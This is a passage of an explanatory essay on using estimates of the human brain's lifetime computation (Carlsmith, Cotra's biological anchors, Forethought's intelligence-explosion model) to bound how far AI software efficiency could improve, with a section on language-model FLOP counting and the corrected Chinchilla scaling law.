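# Human brain learning efficiency as a guide to how far AI software can improve

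## The argument from the brain to the room left for AI software

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often ask how much better AI software could get if the supply of computer chips stopped growing. One way to estimate this is to compare AI training with human learning. A person becomes an expert after two or three decades of experience, and rough estimates exist of how much computation the brain does in that time. Training the largest AI systems takes much more computation. If the person and the machine end up with similar abilities, the machine learns less efficiently, and better software could close at least that gap. It could perhaps go further, since evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible learner.

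The argument is short, and most of the dispute is about its inputs. It needs a few units and terms first.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.5, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOP per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a million seconds, about twelve days, performs 10^21 FLOP. Because the quantities in this subject are so large and uncertain, people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would be 4 OOMs, or 10,000 times, larger.

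Software progress is any improvement in AI that does not come from more computing hardware, such as better algorithms, data and training methods. Hernandez and Brown measured some of this progress in a 2020 study that Astral Codex Ten discusses. They retrained leading image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 model. The 2019 model needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet to reach that level, which is 1.6 OOMs of software progress in seven years.

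Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Astral Codex Ten relies on estimates from the research group Epoch AI that physical compute for the largest training runs has grown 3.6-fold a year, while better algorithms have made each FLOP about 3.0 times more productive each year. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year (3.6 and 3.0 are rounded), or roughly one order of magnitude.

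The room left in software matters most in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI software, the better software makes them better researchers, and progress accelerates even though the hardware stays the same. This acceleration depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, includes a case with r at 2.5 in which every doubling of software raises the pace of progress by about 13%. If the first doubling takes three months, the sixth takes about 1.6 months, and if r never fell, infinitely many doublings would fit into 26 months. That can't happen, so a model of the scenario needs a ceiling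 on software improvement, and Forethought uses the brain to guess where that ceiling is.

### The argument in steps

The argument in its present form goes back to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* Forethought refined it six months later and credited the researcher Carl Shulman with the central comparison. With the later numbers it runs like this:

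1. A human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP between birth and adult expertise. This is an estimate, with a wide margin either way.
2. Training an AI system that can do an expert's research will take more, say 10^28 FLOP. This is partly an estimate and partly a forecast, because the system in question did not exist when Forethought picked the number.
3. Once trained, the two are equally productive per FLOP. This is an assumption.
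4. So some way of learning reaches the same ability on 10,000 times less compute, and software could improve by at least 4 OOMs. This is an inference, and it is only as good as the three claims before it.
5. The brain is probably not the best possible learner, so the effective limit, the level beyond which nobody could improve AI software on given hardware, lies further out. This is a judgement about biology and evolution. No measurement stands behind it.
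6. The total headroom is the distance to the brain plus the distance from the brain to the limit. This is addition. With error ranges, Forethought gets 6 to 16 OOMs.

Comparing 10^24 with 10^28 FLOP of training only measures a gap in learning if the AI system and a human expert's brain do equal amounts of research per FLOP. If the AI system did ten times as much, some of its extra training would have gone into that advantage, and the real gap in learning would be smaller than 4 OOMs. Forethought assumes equal productivity because it fits the scenario. A lab that can run 10^21 FLOP/s could run a million human-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each, which is about what it takes to replace each of a thousand researchers with 30 copies thinking 30 times as fast. That makes the scenario consistent, but it isn't evidence about how real systems compare. Davidson and colleagues, who got 5 OOMs by using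 a then hypothetical GPT-6 trained with 10^29 FLOP, allowed that a computation in GPT-6 might be worth more or less than one in a brain.

People often call the brain an existence proof, a term from mathematics for a proof that something exists, which need not show how to find it. The brain shows that an organ can learn a profession in about thirty years. This doesn't directly show that a computer program could do so on 10^24 FLOP, because that figure isn't a measurement of the brain. Researchers derive it by estimating how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what the neurons do. If 10^15 is enough, a simulated brain raised from infancy would be a program that learns a profession on 10^24 FLOP. But the simulation would start with wiring that evolution produced, which somebody would have to supply. The existence of such a program also wouldn't show how soon anyone will write it, or write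 something as good.

No general learner better than the brain exists, so there is no comparable proof that AI software can improve beyond the brain's level. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a reader asked why the paper allowed for a gain of 3 to 30 times from a fundamentally better learning algorithm, and not 3 million. Davidson conceded that this estimate was especially ungrounded, and that the method had been to ask various people for their guesses and have others review them.

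### From an arrival date to a ceiling

The 10^24 figure entered AI forecasting through a draft report on when transformative AI would arrive, which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated in July 2020. Transformative AI meant AI with an economic effect on the scale of raising world growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, weighed six hypotheses about the compute needed to train such a system. One of them, the lifetime anchor, multiplied an assumed brain speed of 10^15 FLOP/s by the billion seconds (about 32 years) from birth to peak productivity, giving 10^24 FLOP. That was about ten times the compute DeepMind had used for AlphaStar, its system for playing the video game StarCraft. The largest anchor, the compute of all animal brains over evolutionary history, came to 10^41 FLOP.

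Cotra did not think 10^24 FLOP would be enough, even if a human lifetime was the right comparison. She "somewhat arbitrarily" set the median requirement 3 OOMs higher, at 10^27. GPT-3 had trained on about 100 lifetimes of reading and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play, and neither was close to transformative. Human-made artifacts also tend to take 3 to 5 OOMs more energy to make than their natural counterparts. And babies may be born with expectations about faces, language and physics that a machine would have to acquire.

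Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% in her final forecast, as Byrnes (2021) points out in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. A major reason was that it made transformative AI look too cheap. If the anchor were right, there was a large probability that $30 million to $1 billion would already have been enough to build such a system, yet plenty of companies had the money and had not built one. With most of the weight on larger anchors, Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by Astral Codex Ten.

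Those dates now look late, and Astral Codex Ten traces most of the error to a single input. Cotra assumed that software would improve about 1.3-fold a year, but the actual rate was about 3-fold. Because of this and some smaller underestimates, the model had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. A gap of 12 OOMs takes about 22 years to cross at the slower rate and under 12 years at the faster one.

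An error of that kind would not affect the ceiling. Let C(a) be the compute that a learning method *a* needs to reach expert ability. The arrival date depends on C for the methods engineers have, how quickly they find better ones, and how quickly their supply of compute grows. The brain's C may be far from that of any method they use along the way. The ceiling depends on the smallest C among all possible methods, including those nobody has thought of. The brain's method is one of these, so the smallest C can't be larger than the brain's. If the AI system needs 10^28 FLOP and the brain 10^24, the headroom is therefore at least log₁₀(10^28 / 10^24) = 4 OOMs, whatever happens to budgets or chip prices.

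Cotra's worry about how little compute the method would need doesn't apply here either. Byrnes replied that people can't use an algorithm nobody has discovered. That reply is open to dispute as a claim about timing, since it assumes that the brain works by some undiscovered method quite unlike today's neural networks. But it is plainly right about the limit on improvement, because a method that needs little compute counts toward that limit even if nobody finds it for a century. In Forethought's calculation, even the 3 OOMs that Cotra added for the clumsiness of human engineers become room for improvement.

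Holden Karnofsky had already urged a modest reading of Cotra's work in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Unlike a bound on dates, a bound on software needs no growth rates, but it does need a brain figure that a computer could really match. Someone who claims "at least 4 OOMs" can't treat 10^24 as a rough estimate and widen the distribution around it, as a forecaster of dates can.

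### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected Cotra's whole method in a 2021 essay that Astral Codex Ten reviewed alongside the report. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will match humans once computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy in such different ways. Yudkowsky argued that they also use computation differently, so a forecaster who knows neither how the brain uses its operations nor how a future AI will use them learns nothing by comparing the totals. The compute that AI requires depends on how much its builders know, and their knowledge keeps growing.

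This is a serious objection to the dates, although events have not gone quite as Yudkowsky expected. Astral Codex Ten judged that by early 2026 no new paradigm had disrupted the practice of measuring progress in effective compute, but that the expectation of AI well before 2050 looked sound.

The objection is much weaker against treating the brain as a ceiling on the computation needed, and part of it supports doing so. Yudkowsky was confident that a skilled enough builder could make a mind as capable as a human's with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a chip could do as a long chain of fast steps, and a fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one but not the reverse. Byrnes has a similar argument. A laptop multiplies two numbers in nanoseconds, but takes far longer if it has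 to simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator multiplying them. The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is for simulating the brain in the way the laptop simulates the calculator. Anyone who understood the brain's learning method could presumably run it with less computation. Nobody knows how much less, and Byrnes was reasoning from assumptions that he said he did not exactly believe, including that people will be able to understand the method at all.

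The brain's ability to run general intelligence on 20 watts doesn't set a bound on software, because much of the saving may come from the tissue. Davidson and colleagues estimate that current chips perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule, so a brain simulation at 10^15 FLOP/s would draw about 100 watts. On chips ten times as efficient, the same program would draw 10 watts. Counting FLOP avoids this problem only if the count reflects what a computer would need, so Yudkowsky's objection is still a reason to doubt the size of the number. If reproducing the brain's work on real chips took 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime of learning would take 10^26 FLOP, and the 4 OOMs in the argument would shrink to 2.

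### Upward and downward gains

Suppose a lab has enough compute for a training run of 10^28 FLOP, and its software becomes 100 times more efficient. It can now train the same system with 10^26 FLOP, which is a downward gain (the same capability for less compute). Or it can use the full 10^28 FLOP to train a system that would have needed 10^30 FLOP with the old software, which is an upward gain (more capability for the same compute).

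A lab that becomes 100 times more efficient can use the gain downward, to reach the same capability with less compute, or upward, to reach greater capability with the same compute. It couldn't use a gain of 16 orders of magnitude, the top of Forethought's range, entirely downward. Cutting 10^28 FLOP of training compute by that much would leave 10^12 FLOP, which a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in a thousandth of a second, and that is too little to train an expert. Forethought therefore intends its estimates of the room beyond the brain as upward gains, and thinks the downward limits could be much smaller.

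The comparison with the brain is evidence that AI could reach the same ability with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^28. No one has seen what a learner as efficient as the brain could do with 10^28 FLOP, the equivalent of ten thousand lifetimes of learning. To estimate this, Forethought assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep adding as much capability as it has in recent years.

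## How much computation a human lifetime of learning takes

The human side of that comparison, 10^24 FLOP, is 10^15 FLOP/s multiplied by 30 years. A computer might need roughly that speed to match an adult brain. Forecasters round the 30 years from 9.5 × 10^8 seconds to a billion.

The estimate of the brain's speed could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, and possibly by a lot more, while the estimate of learning time can't be wrong by much. The speed estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, who spoke to more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) asks how many FLOP/s a computer with the right software would need to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance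 that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. He also warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the way he found his experts probably favoured lower numbers.

An amount of computation can be "enough" without being the minimum. Carlsmith compares himself to someone who wants to build a brick bridge and has only an old steel one to study. That person can work out a number of bricks that would be sufficient to do the job of the steel, but this doesn't establish the smallest number that would do, or make the steel bridge "equivalent" to any number of bricks. The argument about software requires only a sufficient number. Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it can use, which real machines often lack.

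### Counting spikes and synapses

Carlsmith tried four methods and put most weight on the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce the signals that brain cells send one another. A neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a branching fibre that ends at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. A spike that arrives at a synapse makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Other processes inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest.

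The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Its average firing rate is uncertain. Many older estimates of brain compute assumed about 100 spikes a second, but recordings tend to pick up the busiest cells, and the brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can fire. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. He estimated an average of 0.16 spikes a second for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which would mean that between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second.

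In the simplest model, each spike that arrives at a synapse takes 1 FLOP, which adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The addition needn't be precise. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, while a standard FLOP works on 32-bit numbers. A more elaborate model, in which the effect of a spike changes over about 20 milliseconds, takes about 40 FLOP per spike. Carlsmith allows up to 100 to cover other complications, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the synapses.

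The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the model may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second whether or not a spike arrives, so neurons take about as much computation as synapses. With the simple threshold units of artificial neural networks, updated every 10 milliseconds, the whole brain takes 10^13 FLOP/s. A model by Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many more of the firing patterns of real neurons, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond per neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track the flow of ions through the cell membrane, take 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond per neuron, or about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this last model is more detailed than necessary, and suspects that many computational neuroscientists would agree.

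The estimate also has to include learning, and nobody knows what rule the brain learns by. It may use something like a Hebbian rule, in which a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity on either side of it, and which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. If the brain does something closer to gradient descent, the method engineers use to train artificial neural networks, learning roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Growing new connections adds little because it is rare. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of the tiny spines that carry synapses came and went over two weeks. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which stays within the same range, but he counts this among his largest uncertainties.

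Brain cells also signal in ways this count leaves out. Neurons release peptides that drift through the surrounding tissue, and glia, the other main class of brain cell, respond to synapses and influence them. Carlsmith doubts that these signals add much computation. A neuron may have to spike about 400 times to release one packet of peptide, and a glial cell seems to use only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. He therefore keeps his total at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, with 10^15 in the middle.

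Carlsmith's estimate depends heavily on counting computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, which at a thousand steps a second would alone take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. The method is also hard to trust when nobody has made it work on a small scale. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, they still had no simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions, although computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

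Treating the brain as a very large artificial neural network, with one parameter (an adjustable number) per synapse, gives a similar number without assuming a firing rate. About 17 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons lie outside the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the head. At 1,000 synapses each, they have 1.7 × 10^13 synapses. The cerebellum adds perhaps 10^12, because most of its cells are small and have few connections. Running a network once takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. If the brain needs 100 to 200 milliseconds to get from seeing something to acting on it, it runs five to ten times a second. That makes 2 to 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 4 to 8 × 10^14 if learning doubles the computation, which is just under 10^15. This is only a partial check, because it still depends on the number of synapses. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, also within the usual range, the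 answer would be about ten times larger.

### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

The functional method, as Carlsmith calls it, starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina, which sends its output to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion ten times a second for each fibre, and knew from work on robot vision that each detection takes about 100 calculations. That makes 10^9 calculations a second for the retina. The brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times as large, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses, so the whole brain would perform between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations a second.

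Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to the light level, and signals when an expected flash doesn't come. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict its actual output, and these need far more computation than edge and motion detection. Carlsmith's rough scaling from these networks gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for one retina and 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. He takes this as weak evidence that his range is too low, partly because nobody had shown that the networks needed to be so large. One of them uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict the output of 2,500 cells from a 50-by-50-pixel image. An image classifier that labels the objects in much larger colour pictures, ten times a second, needs about half as much.

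His estimate from the visual cortex starts with that classifier, EfficientNet-B2. It takes 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, which is about the human rate. In the middle case, he guesses that recognising objects as well as a person does would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that this kind of recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity. The visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so 10^12 FLOP/s covers 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain, and the whole brain needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. With other guesses, the estimate ranges from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

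In a shorter account of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith calls these two inputs "very made-up", so the result's agreement with the synapse count doesn't prove much. He does draw the modest conclusion that an answer well above 10^17 seems unlikely, because it would require the classifier to do only about a thousandth of what 1% of the primary visual cortex does. According to AI Impacts' survey *Brain performance in FLOPS*, Eric Drexler made similar comparisons with several other narrow AI systems and concluded that the brain's basic capacity is below 10^15 FLOP/s.

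### Limits from heat and communication

Physics might set an upper limit on how much the brain computes. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. It could perform about 10^21 FLOP/s if each FLOP erased 8 bits, or about 10^19 FLOP/s with today's designs for multiplying numbers.

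This would cap the requirement if the brain worked by doing FLOP, but it may not. In theory a machine can do very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits, so a digital computer could need more than 10^21 FLOP/s to match what the brain does on 20 watts. Carlsmith thinks this unlikely, though he doesn't regard the limit as airtight. Several experts he consulted were confident that the brain's energy budget allows for far more bit erasures than the FLOP a computer would need, and his other methods mostly give lower estimates.

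His last method looks at how much information the brain moves around, on the theory that computing power is of little use if the results can't get where they're needed. Engineers rate supercomputers in traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a machine can follow links through a large random network. A spike crossing a synapse also follows a link. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* puts the brain at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, one to thirty times the record at the time. Leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

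The TEPS figure is an estimate of spikes through synapses, so this approach largely repeats the mechanistic method, with about 500 FLOP per spike instead of 1 to 100. The ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS is also doubtful. Steven Byrnes points out in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that the benchmark sends messages between random points, so on a big machine nearly all of them should have to travel between chips, whereas most connections in a brain are short. He estimates that if 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain 13.5 millimetres across, the traffic between chips would be about a thousandth of AI Impacts' total. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, made a loose comparison and judged that the brain communicates no better than a single V100, a $10,000 graphics chip that performs 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports AI Impacts' and Christiano's results, which differ by at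 least a factor of 100, but vetted neither.

### Neurons that may be more complicated

Most of these estimates treat a neuron as adding up its inputs and firing if the total is high enough. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, branching extensions that can produce their own spikes. Moore and colleagues found in 2017 that dendrites in live animals spiked five to ten times as often as the cell bodies. If each branch does its own calculation, a neuron may be more like a small network.

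Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the branching shape of dendrites limits how much computation they add. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding the inputs takes 1,000 FLOP, and computing whether the neuron fires takes perhaps 10 more. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each of which performs a similar small computation before passing on its result, the total rises from 1,010 FLOP to 1,120. A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so even the most elaborate neuron of this kind would need only about 11 times as much computation as the simple one. But this assumes a model that already processes every input at every time step. In an estimate like Carlsmith's, which counts computation only when spikes arrive, recalculating a hundred or a thousand branches every millisecond could multiply the total by a hundred or a thousand.

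Beniaguev and colleagues tested the complexity of a neuron more directly. Carlsmith examined the 2020 preprint of their work, which appeared in a journal in 2021. They fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of a large neuron from the cortex and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. In the preprint, they needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. Running it takes about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. With 10^11 neurons, the brain would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and 30 years of learning would take 2 × 10^30 FLOP. Nearly all the difficulty came from one type of receptor, NMDA. When the researchers removed it from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

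This is decent evidence that a neuron can be complicated, but I-don't-know-how-many-FLOP complicated is another matter.

The researchers called their network an upper bound and thought that a smaller one probably existed. It had to match every small change in voltage, most of which may not affect a person's behaviour, and the neuron it matched was itself a simulation. Multiplying by 10^11 also treats every neuron as a large cortical one. About 80% of neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells are tiny, but correcting for that would lower the answer by less than an order of magnitude. More fundamentally, predicting a system can take far more computation than the system could be used to perform. Carlsmith gives the example of a supercomputer forecasting a hurricane. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits, which would be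 a good test. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure, but Christiano was very sceptical that the test would succeed.

Copying the brain in finer detail takes even more computation. According to AI Impacts, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that it would take 10^18, 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP/s at the three levels of detail that participants in a brain emulation workshop found most plausible. But emulating a brain is a stricter goal than performing the same tasks.

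### Detail that does no useful computing

The mechanistic method can also overestimate, as Carlsmith shows by applying it to a computer chip, the V100. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might allow 1 FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it would take 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

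Byrnes expects something similar to be true of the brain. Some circuits of neurons only keep a rhythm, by sending a wave of activity round and round. Simulating 30 such neurons and all their connections takes a lot of arithmetic, but a programmer who knew what they were for could replace them with one line of code for a sine wave. Biologists have found similar simplifications in real neurons. In locusts, for example, the complicated electrical behaviour of one neuron that helps the insect dodge collisions seems to amount to taking logarithms, adding and multiplying. The brain may also use many noisy cells to do what one reliable component could. Wärnberg and Kumar suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions.

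For the same reason, Byrnes rejects the 3 OOMs that Cotra added to the lifetime figure, partly on the grounds that human artifacts tend to be less efficient than natural ones. Carlsmith's number is already an estimate of the computation needed to do the brain's work on silicon, so Byrnes thinks Cotra counted the inefficiency twice. His own best guess is far below 10^24 FLOP.

Carlsmith also finds the reasons for a lower number more persuasive than the reasons for a higher one, while noting that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary. This seems right, but using less computation would require knowing what the circuits are doing, and nobody knows that for most of the brain.

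### Which seconds count as learning

Thirty years is a generous allowance for learning. Counting only the first 18 years gives 5.7 × 10^8 seconds. Byrnes would count fewer years, because the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults and haven't spent every minute of their lives learning efficiently. Fifteen years is 4.7 × 10^8 seconds, about half the standard figure.

Excluding eight hours of sleep a night removes another third. Sleep should probably count toward the total computation needed to produce an expert, because the brain stays active during sleep and sleep helps to fix memories, but it should not count toward how much experience the expert has had. Fifteen years of waking life is 3.2 × 10^8 seconds, so the two cuts together lower the total by only half an order of magnitude.

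It is less obvious how much of the brain's activity is learning. Much of it keeps a person breathing and upright, or uses skills the person already has. But an artificial network also has to process an example before it can learn from it, and the usual totals for AI training include that computation. A fair comparison should include it for humans too.

One could instead count only the tissue that a given skill needs. The classic language areas make up about 3 of the 50 or so regions on the standard map of the cortex. If compute were spread evenly across regions, these areas would use 6% of the total, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That might be a fair comparison for a system that only produced fluent text, but an expert's work also draws on memory, planning and vision, and nobody knows how much compute to assign to each. Carlsmith considers a similar exclusion for the cerebellum, which a few people live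 without, but decides against it. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass, and some tasks, such as neurosurgery, may well depend on it.

### Low, central and high cases

The low case below uses the fewest synapses, the slowest firing and the simplest synapse model, and counts 15 years of waking life. The high case uses the high end of each of Carlsmith's ranges and counts all 30 years. The last row uses the neuron model of Beniaguev and colleagues.

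| Case | How the speed arises | FLOP/s | Seconds | Lifetime FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes a second × 1 FLOP | 10^13 | 3.2 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^21 |
| Central | 10^14 spikes through synapses a second × 10 FLOP | 10^15 | 10^9 | 10^24 |
| High | 10^15 synapses × 1 spike a second × 100 FLOP | 10^17 | 10^9 | 10^26 |
| Complex neurons | 10^11 neurons × 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^21 | 10^9 | 2 × 10^30 |

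The low and high cases are 4.5 OOMs apart, and 4 of those come from the speed. Carlsmith says his choices of "low" and "high" were neither principled nor fully independent of one another, so the two cases aren't the ends of a confidence interval. His probabilities are a better guide to the uncertainty. Over a billion seconds, they imply that 10^24 FLOP is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10^30 is needed. That could leave roughly a 40% chance that the true requirement lies between the two, which a forecaster who uses only the 10^24 figure would ignore. Cotra kept this spread by giving the lifetime anchor a probability distribution with the same shape as the one she had drawn from Carlsmith's work.

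## Three kinds of efficiency and why they give different answers

The claim that the brain is "more efficient" than AI could mean any of three things. Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Training compute efficiency is how few FLOP the learner needs to reach that level. Runtime efficiency is how few FLOP a trained system needs to do a given task.

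A learner can be efficient in one of these ways but not in another. A student who reads one textbook ten times and a student who reads ten textbooks once study for about the same number of hours. If they end up equally good, the first student needed a tenth of the data for the same amount of study. Either student could still be fast or slow at answering exam questions.

### Counting the FLOP in a language model

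A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let N be its number of parameters and D the number of tokens it trains on. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out roughly how much arithmetic each token takes. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N FLOP. In training it must also work backwards from its error to find how to adjust each parameter, and this backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one. So:

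- training compute ≈ 6ND FLOP
- runtime compute ≈ 2N FLOP per token

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The formula needs some adjustments for newer models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a small part of the network, so N should count only the active parameters. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, counts them this way when it uses the formula to compare models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, takes more computation per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts the total at 10N per token: 2N for the model to generate an answer, 2N for a reference copy to evaluate it, and 6N for the model to train on it.

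The formulas also leave out the computation a model uses to look back over earlier text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this because their models mostly looked back over 1,024 tokens, but some models now handle a million. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that at this length its DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor. The 2N formula alone would show an increase, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more active parameters.

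### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law predicts a model's error from N and D. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text.

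Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI later found that the published constants did not fit the data. They had no access to the original results, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the paper's figures. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, give these corrected values:

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
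|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original team averaged the errors over its data points instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early. One of the lead authors confirmed the mistake. The mistake also explains the paper's narrow error bars, which Besiroglu and colleagues estimated would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding the constants in the published text made the fit even worse.

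The correction matters most for how a developer should divide a training budget between model size and data. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with the other two methods in the original paper. Even the corrected constants are rough (the standard error on B is 1,293), and the formula may not be the best one. *Skaling* (2026) tests a version in which model size and data interact. On one large set of training runs, that version's error in predicting the loss of larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, though it was barely more accurate on the most distant extrapolations.

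With the corrected constants, a tenfold increase in either parameters or data cuts the corresponding term by slightly more than half and leaves the other unchanged. This is why Hoffmann and colleagues' model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, beat the older Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, on roughly the same training compute. Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 to its loss, and its limited data adds 0.13. For Chinchilla, each adds about 0.08.

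The same formula shows how the three kinds of efficiency can conflict. The models below would all have Chinchilla's loss:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Runtime FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10^23 | 0.7 × 10^11 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 140 billion | 0.8 trillion | 6.6 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^11 |

The largest model is the most data-efficient, the middle one takes the least compute to train, and the smallest takes the least compute to run, but none has better software. A developer who expects heavy use will probably choose the smallest, because 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses.

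### A human and a language model on all three measures

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is convenient to compare with a person because DeepSeek has published its size and how much data it was trained on. It has 49 billion active parameters (out of 1.6 trillion) and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The developers of the strongest closed models don't release these figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates model sizes from how many obscure facts a model can recall, but its estimates for four versions of a model with 1 trillion parameters range from 0.68 to 1.4 trillion. It also estimates total parameters, while the formulas use active parameters.

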